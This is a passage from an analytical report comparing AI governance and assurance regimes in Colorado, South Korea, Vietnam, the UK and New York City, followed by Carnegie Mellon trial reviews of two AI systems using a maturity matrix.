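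The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), has no such defence and mentions neither framework. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. No company is likely ever to use the old defence. The old law was due to start on 30 June 2026, but Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement in April. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it over the summer.

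The defence would make less sense under the new law anyway. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that legislators dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that they dropped impact assessments too. A duty to prevent discrimination is vague, so companies had good reason to want a recognised framework to help show they had done enough. Most of the new duties are easier to check. For example, a copy of an employer's letter would show whether it explained a rejection within 30 days, and a management-system certificate would add little to that evidence.

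The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and several other subjects. A developer must tell the organisations that use its tool what the tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, its known limitations and how to monitor it. The developer must also announce material updates, so the hiring vendor would have this duty by law as well as under its contract with the employer. Developers and the organisations that use their tools must keep records for three years. These may include version numbers and change logs, which would give a later reviewer a better chance of finding out which model produced a disputed ranking.

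In Colorado, a person who receives an unfavourable decision can ask for "meaningful human review", which the user of the tool must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not default to the tool's output. The recruiters in the hiring case had the authority but often looked only at the tool's score and explanation. An employer that handled applicants' requests this way would probably break the law, and planting wrong rejections would be a good way to test for this. The law therefore gives outside reviewers a usable criterion for human review, but it doesn't require anyone to commission an outside review.

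Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. The attorney general must normally send a notice of any curable violation and allow 60 days to fix it, but can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. The notice rule expires in 2030. It is the closest Colorado now comes to rewarding a company for finding its own faults, though the company benefits from fixing the violation regardless of who found it. A review could hurt a company that ignores it, because a report describing the violation would be evidence that the company knew.

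The state seems to expect to do little inspecting itself. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee.

Compliance with the new law is no defence against other claims. A rejected applicant can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination law, and liability is then divided between the tool's developer and its user according to fault. Neither can use a contract to pass on the cost of its own discriminatory conduct, except a developer whose tool was used in ways it did not intend. An employer therefore cannot rely on a vendor's promise to pay for everything, so it has some reason to test the tool. The test results might also help a court decide who was at fault, although the law gives them no special weight.

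Colorado's legislators kept some credit for obeying other laws, but the state now gives none for following a voluntary standard. Insurers subject to the state's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. A lender can send a single notice under federal credit law if the notice also contains what Colorado requires.

### South Korea's preference for certified products

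South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and also applies to companies abroad, according to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026). Its strictest rules for ordinary business uses concern "high-impact" AI. High-impact areas include hiring, loan screening and, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the assessment of school pupils.

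Article 30 of the amended text from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) is headed "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness". It lets the ministry help private organisations that run such schemes voluntarily, for example by paying for research, equipment or training, and help smaller companies that want to use them. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* likewise describes the law as supporting "self-verification and certification by AI-related organisations".

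A company that offers high-impact AI must make an effort to obtain verification or certification beforehand, but faces no fine under the Act if it fails to get one. The incentive comes from public purchasing, because a public body that wants to use high-impact AI must give priority consideration to products and services that have been through verification or certification. This could matter a great deal to a company that sells recruitment software to ministries, but one that sells only to private employers gets no comparable legal benefit.

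The preference is for products and services, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers the vendor's management system, would not fit it well. Article 30 also does not set a level of assurance, so a public buyer should ask how much testing took place. Otherwise, a short questionnaire could earn the same priority as a month of tests.

Under Article 35, companies should also try to assess how high-impact AI affects people's basic rights, and assessed products get preference in public purchasing. A company can carry out the impact assessment itself, so a public body may favour a product that no outsider has examined.

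Companies can also ask the ministry to confirm whether their AI is high-impact, and many probably will. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the US technology think tank ITIF, criticised the Act for broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers" that could misdirect oversight. The confirmation only settles which rules apply, so a vendor that advertised it as government approval of its hiring tool would be misleading its customers, much as some holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates do.

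South Korea's binding duties on high-impact AI, such as managing risks and keeping people in control, apply whether or not anyone has certified the product. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, from the US International Trade Administration, advises American companies to assess their compliance before launch, which they can do without an outside reviewer.

### Vietnam's two routes

Vietnam's rules look much more like the EU's. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025), in force since 1 March 2026, requires a conformity assessment before anyone puts a high-risk system into service, and another after significant changes. The provider cannot lawfully offer the system for use without an assessment result.

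Article 13 requires high-risk systems on a special list to be assessed by a conformity assessment body that is registered or recognised under Vietnamese law. For all other high-risk systems, the provider can do the assessment itself or hire such a body. Assessment bodies must be independent and technically capable, and the state supervises them periodically.

Under the criteria in Article 14, the provider has to manage risks, ensure that its data are good enough for the system's purpose, keep technical documents and operation logs, and design the system so that people can supervise it and intervene. The result concerns a particular system, though much of the evidence will be about the provider's procedures. As in the EU, the law sets no maximum error rate. It also requires data quality only within the provider's "technical capabilities", which gives a weak provider some room to argue that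 it did its best.

An assessor in Vietnam may see little of the model. Providers do not have to reveal source code, detailed algorithms or parameters when authorities or the public ask for an explanation. Vietnamese law also has no equivalent of the EU rule that gives notified bodies access to training and test data, so an assessor may have to negotiate for that access.

#### Which systems need an outsider

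The Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) took effect on 15 August. It lists 46 kinds of system, and 31 of them are in transport, by the count in Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026). Only six of the 46 need an outside certificate:

- systems that make final decisions on who qualifies for government support for ethnic minorities
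- systems that automatically stop or recover benefits on suspicion of fraud
- systems that automatically allocate public money or support
- systems that infer people's ethnicity or religion for administrative purposes
- surgical robots that treat patients without a professional's confirmation of each adjustment
- large-scale biometric identification in public-interest civil cases

The provider can assess the remaining 40 itself. They include software that keeps aircraft apart without a controller's approval and systems that fly a plane through an emergency without the pilot. However, aviation has its own approval rules, and the list refers to the type certification of older autopilots. Four of the six kinds that need a certificate involve decisions about ethnicity, religion or support for minorities, where an affected person might find it hard to challenge the state.

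Hiring tools are not on Vietnam's list of high-risk AI systems. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that the high-risk duties apply only to listed systems, so the hiring vendor would not even need a self-assessment. The same tool is high-risk in the EU and high-impact in South Korea.

Many entries also apply only if nobody approves the system's output. Automated lending is on the list if the system makes the final decision, no credit officer independently approves it, and the loan reaches a threshold set by the central bank. A bank could avoid the high-risk rules by adding an officer to approve the decisions. This is a safeguard if the officer reads the file. If the officer approves whatever the system recommends, as the recruiters often did, the bank no longer has to assess the system, but most of the risk remains. Regulators could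 argue that such approval is not independent, but they would need evidence of how the officers work, which no assessor would have been required to collect.

#### The assessment in practice

Decree 142, which took effect on 1 May 2026, sets out some of the procedure. According to VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026), the provider first classifies its system and prepares the technical documents. It then assesses the system or has it assessed, publishes the results on a national portal and monitors the risks. The provider must repeat the assessment after an incident or a significant change to the system's functions or data sources. Retraining a lending model on another bank's customer data could easily count as a change of data source.

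The same law firm wrote in May that it was unclear which organisations had a licence to assess. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) reported in June that the portal had not opened and that guidance on assessment methods was still to come. If licensed assessors are still hard to find, time is short. Six kinds of system need an outside certificate. Five of them do not fall under healthcare, education or finance, so systems of those kinds that are already running must comply by 1 March 2027. Surgical robots in use before 15 August 2026 have until 1 September 2027.

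The state gives small companies more help than most countries do. It helps start-ups and small and medium-sized firms pay for the assessment, and offers free sample documents and self-assessment tools. Results from a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial under relaxed rules, can also be a basis for recognising a conformity assessment.

In Vietnam, passing the assessment does not protect a provider from claims. Tilleke & Gibbins note that providers of listed systems are strictly liable for damage, even if they have complied fully. In Colorado, too, a company can comply with the AI law and still have to pay for the harm its system causes.

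### The British market for assurance

The United Kingdom has no general law requiring outside review of AI, although rules for particular products, such as medical devices, may require it. In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a plan for the AI assurance market, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). It reports that more than 524 companies work in AI assurance and that together they added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The department thought their annual contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to wider use of AI came down.

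That forecast implies growth of about 30% a year for 11 years, and it depends on AI adoption as much as on demand for reviews. The department includes developers and users of AI among those who can carry out assurance, and says third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market, so the figure of 524 is not a count of independent reviewers.

In the roadmap, the department's main concern about those firms is the quality of their reviews. Buyers cannot easily tell a thorough review from a superficial one. Standards for the work are still immature, few people have both auditing experience and knowledge of machine learning, and reviewers often struggle to get the information they need from AI companies. To address this, the department considered certifying the professionals who carry out reviews, the processes they use, or the firms that employ them.

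Certifying the professional, certifying the process and accrediting the firm would each have caught different faults in the review of the hiring tool. A certified professional should know not to rely on the recruiters' sign-offs. A certified process could require planted errors in every review of human oversight, which would make results comparable between vendors, but a fixed method soon becomes outdated when the technology changes. Accrediting the firm would bring checks on impartiality and record-keeping, but it would not guarantee a good team, since ISO/IEC 42006 accepts some audit leaders with little experience.

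The department favoured starting with the professionals, and planned a voluntary code of ethics before any formal certification. This order is reasonable for a young field, because people can apply good judgement to different kinds of system while methods are still changing. But because the code is voluntary, a firm that ignores it can go on selling reviews.

The government that wrote the roadmap has since left office. The official website now labels the document as the work of the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government", so a company cannot safely assume that later governments will carry it out. Meanwhile, firms can gain accreditation by an older route, as BSI did for ISO/IEC 42001, but that accreditation does not show whether BSI is good at testing models.

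### Selling one lending system in all four places

Suppose a company sells software that scores borrowers and approves or refuses loans without a credit officer. The company already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a technical file on the software, and a report by independent testers who compared approval rates between groups of Colorado applicants. In Vietnam, the loans are large enough that the software falls under the high-risk list.

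| Evidence | Colorado | South Korea | Vietnam | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | No legal credit | Shows how the company manages risk, but does not certify the product | Does not replace the conformity assessment | Some customers may ask for it |
| Technical file | Supplies most of the information owed to lenders | Supports an application for certification | Supports the risk classification and the self-assessment | Answers customers' questions |
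| Independent test of approval rates | May help in a discrimination case | May support certification, after tests on Korean borrowers | May support the self-assessment, after tests on Vietnamese borrowers | Useful to a bank, after tests on British borrowers |
| Version and change records | Help to meet the three-year duty to keep records | Show which version the certificate covers | Show when a new assessment is due | Show whether old test results still apply |

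The technical file is the easiest part to reuse in other countries, because a description of the software's purpose, training data and known limits is much the same everywhere. Tilleke & Gibbins report that Vietnam's decree recognises equivalent international standards for technical documentation. The company would need to translate the file and add local details, such as which Vietnamese banks use the software and who supervises it. The company also needs a legal contact point in Vietnam, but it does not need a commercial presence or an authorised representative there, because lending software is not among the six kinds of system that require an outside certificate.

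None of the four jurisdictions accepts the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that the lending software meets a legal requirement. Getting certified may still save work, because the company can reuse its risk management procedures when it writes the Vietnamese self-assessment or prepares for certification in South Korea.

The test results are the hardest part to reuse in another country. Suppose that in Colorado the software approved 450 of 1,000 applicants from one ethnic group and 500 of 1,000 from another. The impact ratio is 0.90, with a 95% interval of about 0.82 to 0.99, so the whole interval is above a minimum of 0.80. The data do not include ethnic minorities in Vietnam, so the result does not show how the software treats them. If the company repeats the test there with 1,000 applicants from the majority but only 100 from a minority, and finds the same approval rates, the ratio is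 still 0.90. The interval widens to about 0.72 to 1.13, however, so the company can no longer rule out a ratio below the minimum. It can reuse the testers' method and threshold, but it has to collect new data.

The way a lender uses the software can also change the company's legal duties and the evidence it needs. If a Vietnamese bank has a credit officer independently approve each loan, the software is no longer on the high-risk list and the company no longer needs the self-assessment. Colorado's law would still cover the software, because it is enough that the score affects the decision. The company's earlier tests examined the software working alone, so they would provide no evidence about the officers. Before the company tells anyone that a person checks every loan, it should ask the testers to plant some plainly wrong recommendations among the bank's files to see whether the officers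 catch them.

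## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Unlike Colorado, South Korea, Vietnam and the United Kingdom, New York City requires an outsider to examine hiring software that plays a large enough part in the decision. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has carried out a "bias audit" of it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

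The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The employer is responsible for complying, although a vendor can commission an audit for its customers to use. The auditor must have had no part in developing, selling or using the tool, no job with the employer or vendor, and no significant financial interest in either. DCWP does not approve or list auditors.

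### What the auditor calculates

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for the 14 combinations of the two. These groups come from a form that US employers use to report the make-up of their workforce to the federal government. The auditor also reports how many people the calculation leaves out because their sex or ethnicity is unknown.

If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can hide a large difference in who gets interviews. Suppose 400 people apply, half from each of two groups, and 100 from each group score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 40, and 30 come from one group and 10 from the other, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

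The city's rule includes a worked example of a tool that screened 2,571 applicants. Of the 23 ratios, only the one for Native American women, 0.79, is below 0.80. The tool selected seven of the 17 Native American women, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The 95% interval for the 0.79 ratio runs from about 0.44 to 1.40.

An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which would include these 17 women. This is defensible because so few cases are weak evidence. The auditor must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and selection rate, so readers could calculate the ratio themselves. But the main results could omit the only possible warning sign in the example.

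Small groups can also distort other groups' ratios. In the city's other example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". One of the two groups with the highest rate consists of four men, three of whom scored above the median. If the fourth had too, the ratio for Asian women would have dropped from 0.33 to about 0.25, even with no change in the women's scores. The auditor could not leave these men out of the ratios, because they make up 2.4% of the data.

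Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer that published the ratio of 0.33 could keep using the tool without violating the law. DCWP confirms in its guidance that the law requires no specific action, whatever the audit shows. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a rejected applicant could use the published figures as evidence.

### Which data the auditor uses

The auditor normally uses records of the tool's actual use, which may come from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed data or has never used the tool. The employers do not have to be hiring for similar jobs.

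Pooling gives the auditor larger samples, but it can conceal a problem at one employer. Suppose the vendor's other customers supplied records on 10,000 applicants from each of two groups, and the tool selected 30% of each group. At one employer, 500 people from each group applied, and the tool selected 15% of one group and 30% of the other. That employer's own ratio is 0.50, but it can lawfully publish the pooled ratio of 0.98.

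If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead, but must explain why and describe where the data came from. DCWP has not defined statistical significance or set requirements for test data, but it forbids auditors from guessing people's sex or ethnicity, for example from their names. An employer may restrict the records to a certain period or region, and the summary should explain any limit.

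*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on access and evidence in AI auditing, points out that the rules also let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two audits of the same tool could therefore differ even if both auditors calculated correctly.

### What a bias audit leaves out

The required calculations do not cover age, disability or religion, although US law forbids discrimination on all three grounds. They also do not measure whether the tool picks good employees. The earlier review of the hypothetical hiring tool shows how much a bias audit can miss.

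| Finding about the hiring tool | Does the law require the employer to publish it? |
|---|---|
| The impact ratio was 0.80 | Yes, if the auditor uses selection rates |
| The 95% interval ran from 0.62 to 1.03 | No |
| Recruiters reversed only 20 of 50 wrong rejections | No |
| The alarm could not detect a rise in wrong rejections | No |

An auditor may report more than the minimum, but the employer has little reason to pay for it. The minimum is so well defined that software can do much of the audit. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a program that their auditing firm, Eticas.ai, built to automate the tests. They say that other cities should address several problems before copying the law, including its coverage of groups, its metrics and the reliability of the data.

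### The search for published audits

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether job seekers could find the audits and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job advertisements of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers chose the employers at random from a list made up mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates or were leading providers of internships, so the results are more informative about professional jobs than about warehouse or restaurant jobs.

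| Employers | Number searched | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With New York City jobs on offer | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no such jobs at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent by email or post. They may also have overlooked some documents, as a real job seeker might. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and these replies provided two more audits.

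Wright and colleagues explain that these figures do not establish a compliance rate of 5%, because the law does not cover every employer that uses hiring software. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people, so two employers can use identical software and have different duties. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and does not have to publish or justify that decision. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

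The researchers call this "null compliance": an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be hiding a bad result. Outsiders therefore don't know what share of the employers covered by the law have posted an audit. If only 20 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used a tool that the law covers, the 14 audits would mean that 70% had posted one. If 200 did, the figure would be 7%.

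The employer in the hiring case could probably argue that the law does not cover it, because officially the score does not have to outweigh everything else. In practice, its recruiters often skipped the CV, but job seekers cannot see the logs that show this.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found in posted audits were below 0.80, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.80 before the search began, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

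Employers have a motive to publish selectively. DCWP fines for posting nothing could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a poor ratio would help the people suing. The recent federal retreat from cases about unintended discrimination may weaken this motive, but applicants can still sue. The evidence does not prove that employers hide bad results, and favourable pooling or good software could explain some of the pattern. Still, the posted audits cannot be assumed to be a fair sample of the tools in use.

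### The auditors' difficulties

For the companion study, *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) sent 42 invitations and interviewed 17 auditors and other specialists between July 2023 and January 2024. Not every auditor with a published report agreed to take part, and many who took part sell audits or related services. Their accounts are good evidence of what kinds of problem occur, but not of how often.

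Access to data was a common problem. The law binds the employer, but the vendor often holds the records and may refuse to release them, citing trade secrets or confidentiality agreements. One auditor said that getting vendors to cooperate was "one of the biggest obstacles" to compliance. Some employers had never collected data on ethnicity or sex and wrongly concluded that their tools could not be biased.

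Interviewees also described breaches of the ban on guessed data. Some auditors inferred people's ethnicity or sex from their names, and one client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women. An impact ratio based on that assumption is meaningless, but readers could not know this unless the summary described the data honestly.

An auditor could produce a flattering result without inventing data. One interviewee said it would be easy to "pick rows that would give stellar results" because the guidance barely covers sampling, but added that they would never do it. The rules on who counts as an auditor also confused people. In some early audits, the auditor was another department of the employer, even though the rule excludes anyone with an employment relationship with the employer.

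Groves and colleagues found some benefits, as some clients documented their AI systems in one place for the first time and staff began to discuss how the company should use them. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using AI hiring tools for New York jobs to comply with the law. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because the law does not require a bias audit of the recruiters who took over.

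### The State Comptroller's check on the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The office's staff interviewed officials, tested the complaints system and repeated some of DCWP's own checks. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), they concluded that enforcement was "ineffective".

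DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm offers bias audits, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. DCWP had a formal workbook for such checks but did not use it, and it did not consult the city's technology office, though it could have.

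One company could account for several of the 17 potential violations, and no tribunal has ruled on them. The 32 companies are an unusual group, because DCWP took them from researchers' lists of employers that had posted audits. The comparison is strong evidence that DCWP's checks were poor, but it cannot show how many employers posted nothing when they should have.

DCWP relies mainly on complaints to find those employers, but the complaints system worked badly. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

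A better helpline would solve only part of the problem. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites complaints about a missing audit, summary or notice, but an applicant who receives no notice may not know that the employer used a tool.

### The city's reply and the changes of 2026

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak, since an agency that rarely looks for violations will find little evidence of them. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. DCWP promised to route and record complaints properly, check whether companies renew their audits each year, consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations.

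DCWP declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. The promised changes should therefore improve its checks of employers that post audits more than its ability to find employers that do not.

Enforcement may still become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, predicts more aggressive action from DCWP under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. The forecast covers the agency's work in general and does not show that hiring software is a priority. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees. The study could supply some of the evidence about harm that bias audits lack.

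### Lessons for other laws

Unlike most AI laws, Local Law 144 gives auditors a measurable criterion, the impact ratio. Two auditors with the same data should get the same ratio, and a regulator can check the arithmetic in minutes. But an employer can comply without treating anyone more fairly. It can publish a bad ratio and keep using the tool, rely on a pooled result, or give the tool slightly less weight so that the law no longer requires an audit.

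Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. This is probably the most useful change, because employers could no longer escape the law by redescribing their procedures. Wright and colleagues also propose a common public repository for the audits. Groves and colleagues support the repository and suggest placing duties on vendors as well. Those duties would help auditors get data, but they could be difficult for the city to enforce because it has limited authority over distant software companies.

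Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio, which would give the audit consequences. But it would make the choice of data matter even more, because an employer with a ratio of 0.50 could pass by joining a large enough data pool. The law would have to require each employer's own figures alongside the pooled ones, with uncertainty intervals, so that a regulator did not punish or clear a tool based on 17 applicants.

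Even a good minimum impact ratio would not protect people from recruiters who approve whatever the tool recommends. To do that, a law needs a criterion for the recruiters' review, such as the share of deliberately planted wrong rejections that they catch. This figure is as easy to publish as an impact ratio but costs more to produce.

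## Two trial reviews by Carnegie Mellon researchers

Kim and colleagues designed a review that follows an AI system from the first proposal to monitoring after launch. It is much broader than a New York bias audit, which produces a set of ratios and does not require the auditor to ask why anyone built the software or whether its users wanted it. Partly because of this breadth, they call their review assurance rather than an audit. They tried it on two real systems: a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, and a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance.

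### The four instruments

The reviewer first identifies by name the people in six roles: the leaders who set the goals, the designers, the developers, the deployers who test the system and fit it into existing work, the end-users, and the communities the system affects. One person can have several roles.

The reviewer then plans the interviews using a responsibility matrix, a grid with the six roles down the side and five stages along the top: deciding whether and how to use AI, preparing data, building the model, testing it, and running and monitoring it. Each cell records how much responsibility a role had at that stage, so the reviewer knows whom to question most closely about each stage. Kim and colleagues leave the cells blank because responsibilities differ between systems. Leaving them blank gives the reviewer some influence over the result, since a team gets the top score for involving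 people only if their involvement matches the completed grid.

Following the interview protocol, reviewers ask everyone what a person in their role should consider at each stage, how they carried out their responsibilities and what they would change. They ask deployers how they know when to return to an earlier version of the model, and may ask leaders what would make them shut the system down. End-users get only one main question specific to their role, about how they use the output to make a decision, and the recruiters in the hiring case might have sincerely answered that they read the CVs.

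The reviewer also collects the data, source code, models and documents. The scores for the team's process are based on the interviews, and the scores for the outcomes are based on this material. Both sets go into the maturity matrix, a table that describes four levels of practice for each subject.

Finally, the reviewer fills in a report. The project's blank template, *AI Assurance Report*, has spaces for the system, the date, the people interviewed and the material examined. The version in the study's appendix adds an opinion, ratings and recommendations, but has no space for the model version or the level of assurance. The opinion is worded positively, much like an accountant's reasonable-assurance conclusion, so a reader could overestimate how much work supports it.

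### Scoring process and outcome separately

The reviewer scores each of the matrix's 41 rows twice. The row on responding to harm shows the difference between the two scores.

| Score | Process: what the team has considered | Outcome: what the team has put in place |
|---|---|---|
| 1, lagging | Nothing about how to respond to harm | No system for responding |
| 2, basic | Some responses, but perhaps not turning the model off | Basic safeguards; a way to restore an earlier model, perhaps untested; no automatic detection |
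| 3, intermediate | Responses to the likeliest and most serious situations, including turning the model off | A clear plan with assigned roles, automatic alerts and a tested way to restore an earlier model |
| 4, industry-leading | Responses to a sufficient number of different situations | All of this in real time, with logs of incidents, decisions and results |

Suppose the hiring vendor's managers had agreed when to turn the tool off, but nobody had ever tried to restore the previous model. The vendor could score 3 for process and 2 for outcome. A single combined score would not show that a well-considered plan might fail when needed.

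In this row, "outcome" means what the team built, not what happened to applicants. Even a score of 4 does not require evidence that the arrangements prevented harm. The outcome score therefore mostly measures implementation, with some evidence of operation where the team has tested its procedures.

The lowest score determines the rating for each stage, and the lowest stage rating becomes the rating for the whole system.

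| Lowest result in a stage | Stage rating |
|---|---|
| The reviewer lacks the access needed to score a row | 1: inadequate access |
| A score of 1 | 2: does not meet baseline expectations |
| A score of 2 | 3: meets the baseline, but without evidence of best practice |
| A score of 3 or 4 | 4: meets best practice |

The vendor's untested procedure would thus limit the whole tool to a rating of 3. This strictness is useful because a company cannot make up for a weak safeguard with excellent documents elsewhere. But it also means that a single mistaken score can put a system below the baseline. Suppose a system deserves at least a 2 on every row, and a reviewer has a 2% chance of wrongly giving each row a 1. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one among 82 scores is 1 − 0.98^82, or about 81%.

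Another problem is that the rule on access could let a company that expects a 2 (failing the baseline) receive a 1 (inadequate access) by withholding one important document. The 1 may sound less damaging, so a reader should also check the ratings for the separate stages.

Much of the wording also leaves room for disagreement, because reviewers have to decide whether a team considered a "sufficient number" of risks or whether a benefit is "somewhat reasonable". The accountants' test of reliable criteria requires that two reviewers would give the same scores, but Kim and colleagues did not report whether they would. Two of the researchers found substantial agreement in how they had sorted three interview transcripts into themes, but that is a different task from grading a system.

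The rows on stakeholder engagement also contain a drafting mistake. In four of the five stages, the description of the highest outcome score refers to input that "has not been incorporated". Taken literally, this wording would allow a team to get top marks for ignoring stakeholders' input. An experienced reviewer would notice the mistake, but the template's instructions are to reuse the matrix's wording in recommendations.

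### The trials

| | Document-tagging tool | Housing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Private firm with over 1,000 employees | Public agency with over 1,000 employees |
| State of the project | Already shut down | In testing |
| People interviewed | Four: a designer, a developer, someone who was both developer and deployer, and a leader | Seven: three people who each designed, developed and deployed the tool, a leader, and three end-users |
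| Roles not interviewed | End-users and affected people | Affected people |
| Data, performance results or documents collected | None | None |

Two members of the research team carried out the reviews, and each interview lasted between one and two hours. The researchers used the interviews about the document-tagging tool to write the matrix, applied the matrix to the same tool, and then added missing questions to the protocol before starting on the housing tool. Therefore, only the housing review tested the method on a system that had not influenced its design.

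#### The document-tagging tool

The firm wanted a tool to label documents in a standard way and speed up later processing. The leader the researchers interviewed said the business was eager "to show that they're doing something in the AI domain". Senior people pushed the project forward despite little evidence that it was technically feasible.

The intended users had little say in the early decisions. The designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". It was poorly received in testing, and the firm never deployed it.

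This is a plausible account of a failed project, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The leader who described the firm's motives had joined later to deal with modelling problems and had taken no part in the original decision. The researchers did not interview any of the intended users or collect the project's documents. A business case or the minutes of an early meeting could have confirmed the account or shown that the firm had better reasons.

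#### The housing tool

The agency hoped to improve how it allocated housing resources. One end-user said they wanted concrete information about the model's downstream impact but had no way to get it. That is a serious gap in a tool that could affect who receives housing, but the tool was still in testing, so the agency had time to fix it.

The matrix might not have prompted the agency to fix it, though. In the monitoring row, only the outcome description for score 4 mentions tracking impact, and the template calls for recommendations only on scores of 1 and 2. If the agency tracked its data and the model's outputs well, it could score 3 and receive no recommendation from that row, even if its staff still did not know what happened to the people seeking housing.

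Lost knowledge was also a problem for the review. Three successive teams had developed the tool, and the same end-user found it hard to answer questions about work done long before. The end-user said the questions were far from how they normally thought, and doubted that people in need of housing would understand them at all. The researchers did not interview any of those people, who had the most to lose from a bad allocation.

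#### The missing ratings and recommendations

Kim and colleagues published no ratings or specific recommendations for the two systems. They limited the detail to protect the organisations' anonymity, so the reviewers may have given advice in private. They recommend more generally that organisations commission outside reviews early and that researchers develop better ways to evaluate projects at the proposal stage.

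Neither system could have received a full rating, because the outcome scores depend on data, models and documents, and the researchers collected none. They link this to the difficulty outsiders often have in getting such material when no law requires its disclosure. Under the method's rules, a reviewer without that access would have to rate the whole system 1. The trials therefore tested the interviews far more than the outcome half of the method.

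### The specialists' opinions

The researchers also sought opinions from people who work in AI assurance, auditing or governance. A data scientist and a director, both from large financial services companies, each spoke to them for about 90 minutes. Both saw a short presentation of the method, but neither used it on a system.

Both specialists were positive about the method. The data scientist thought it would promote "a mutual understanding of what good looks like", and the director expected experienced professionals to learn it easily. The only comparable methods they knew of were internal, which suggests a public one would fill a gap. But the researchers found the specialists through personal networks and referrals. People in large financial companies are also used to formal reviews, so a small software firm might find the method much harder to follow.

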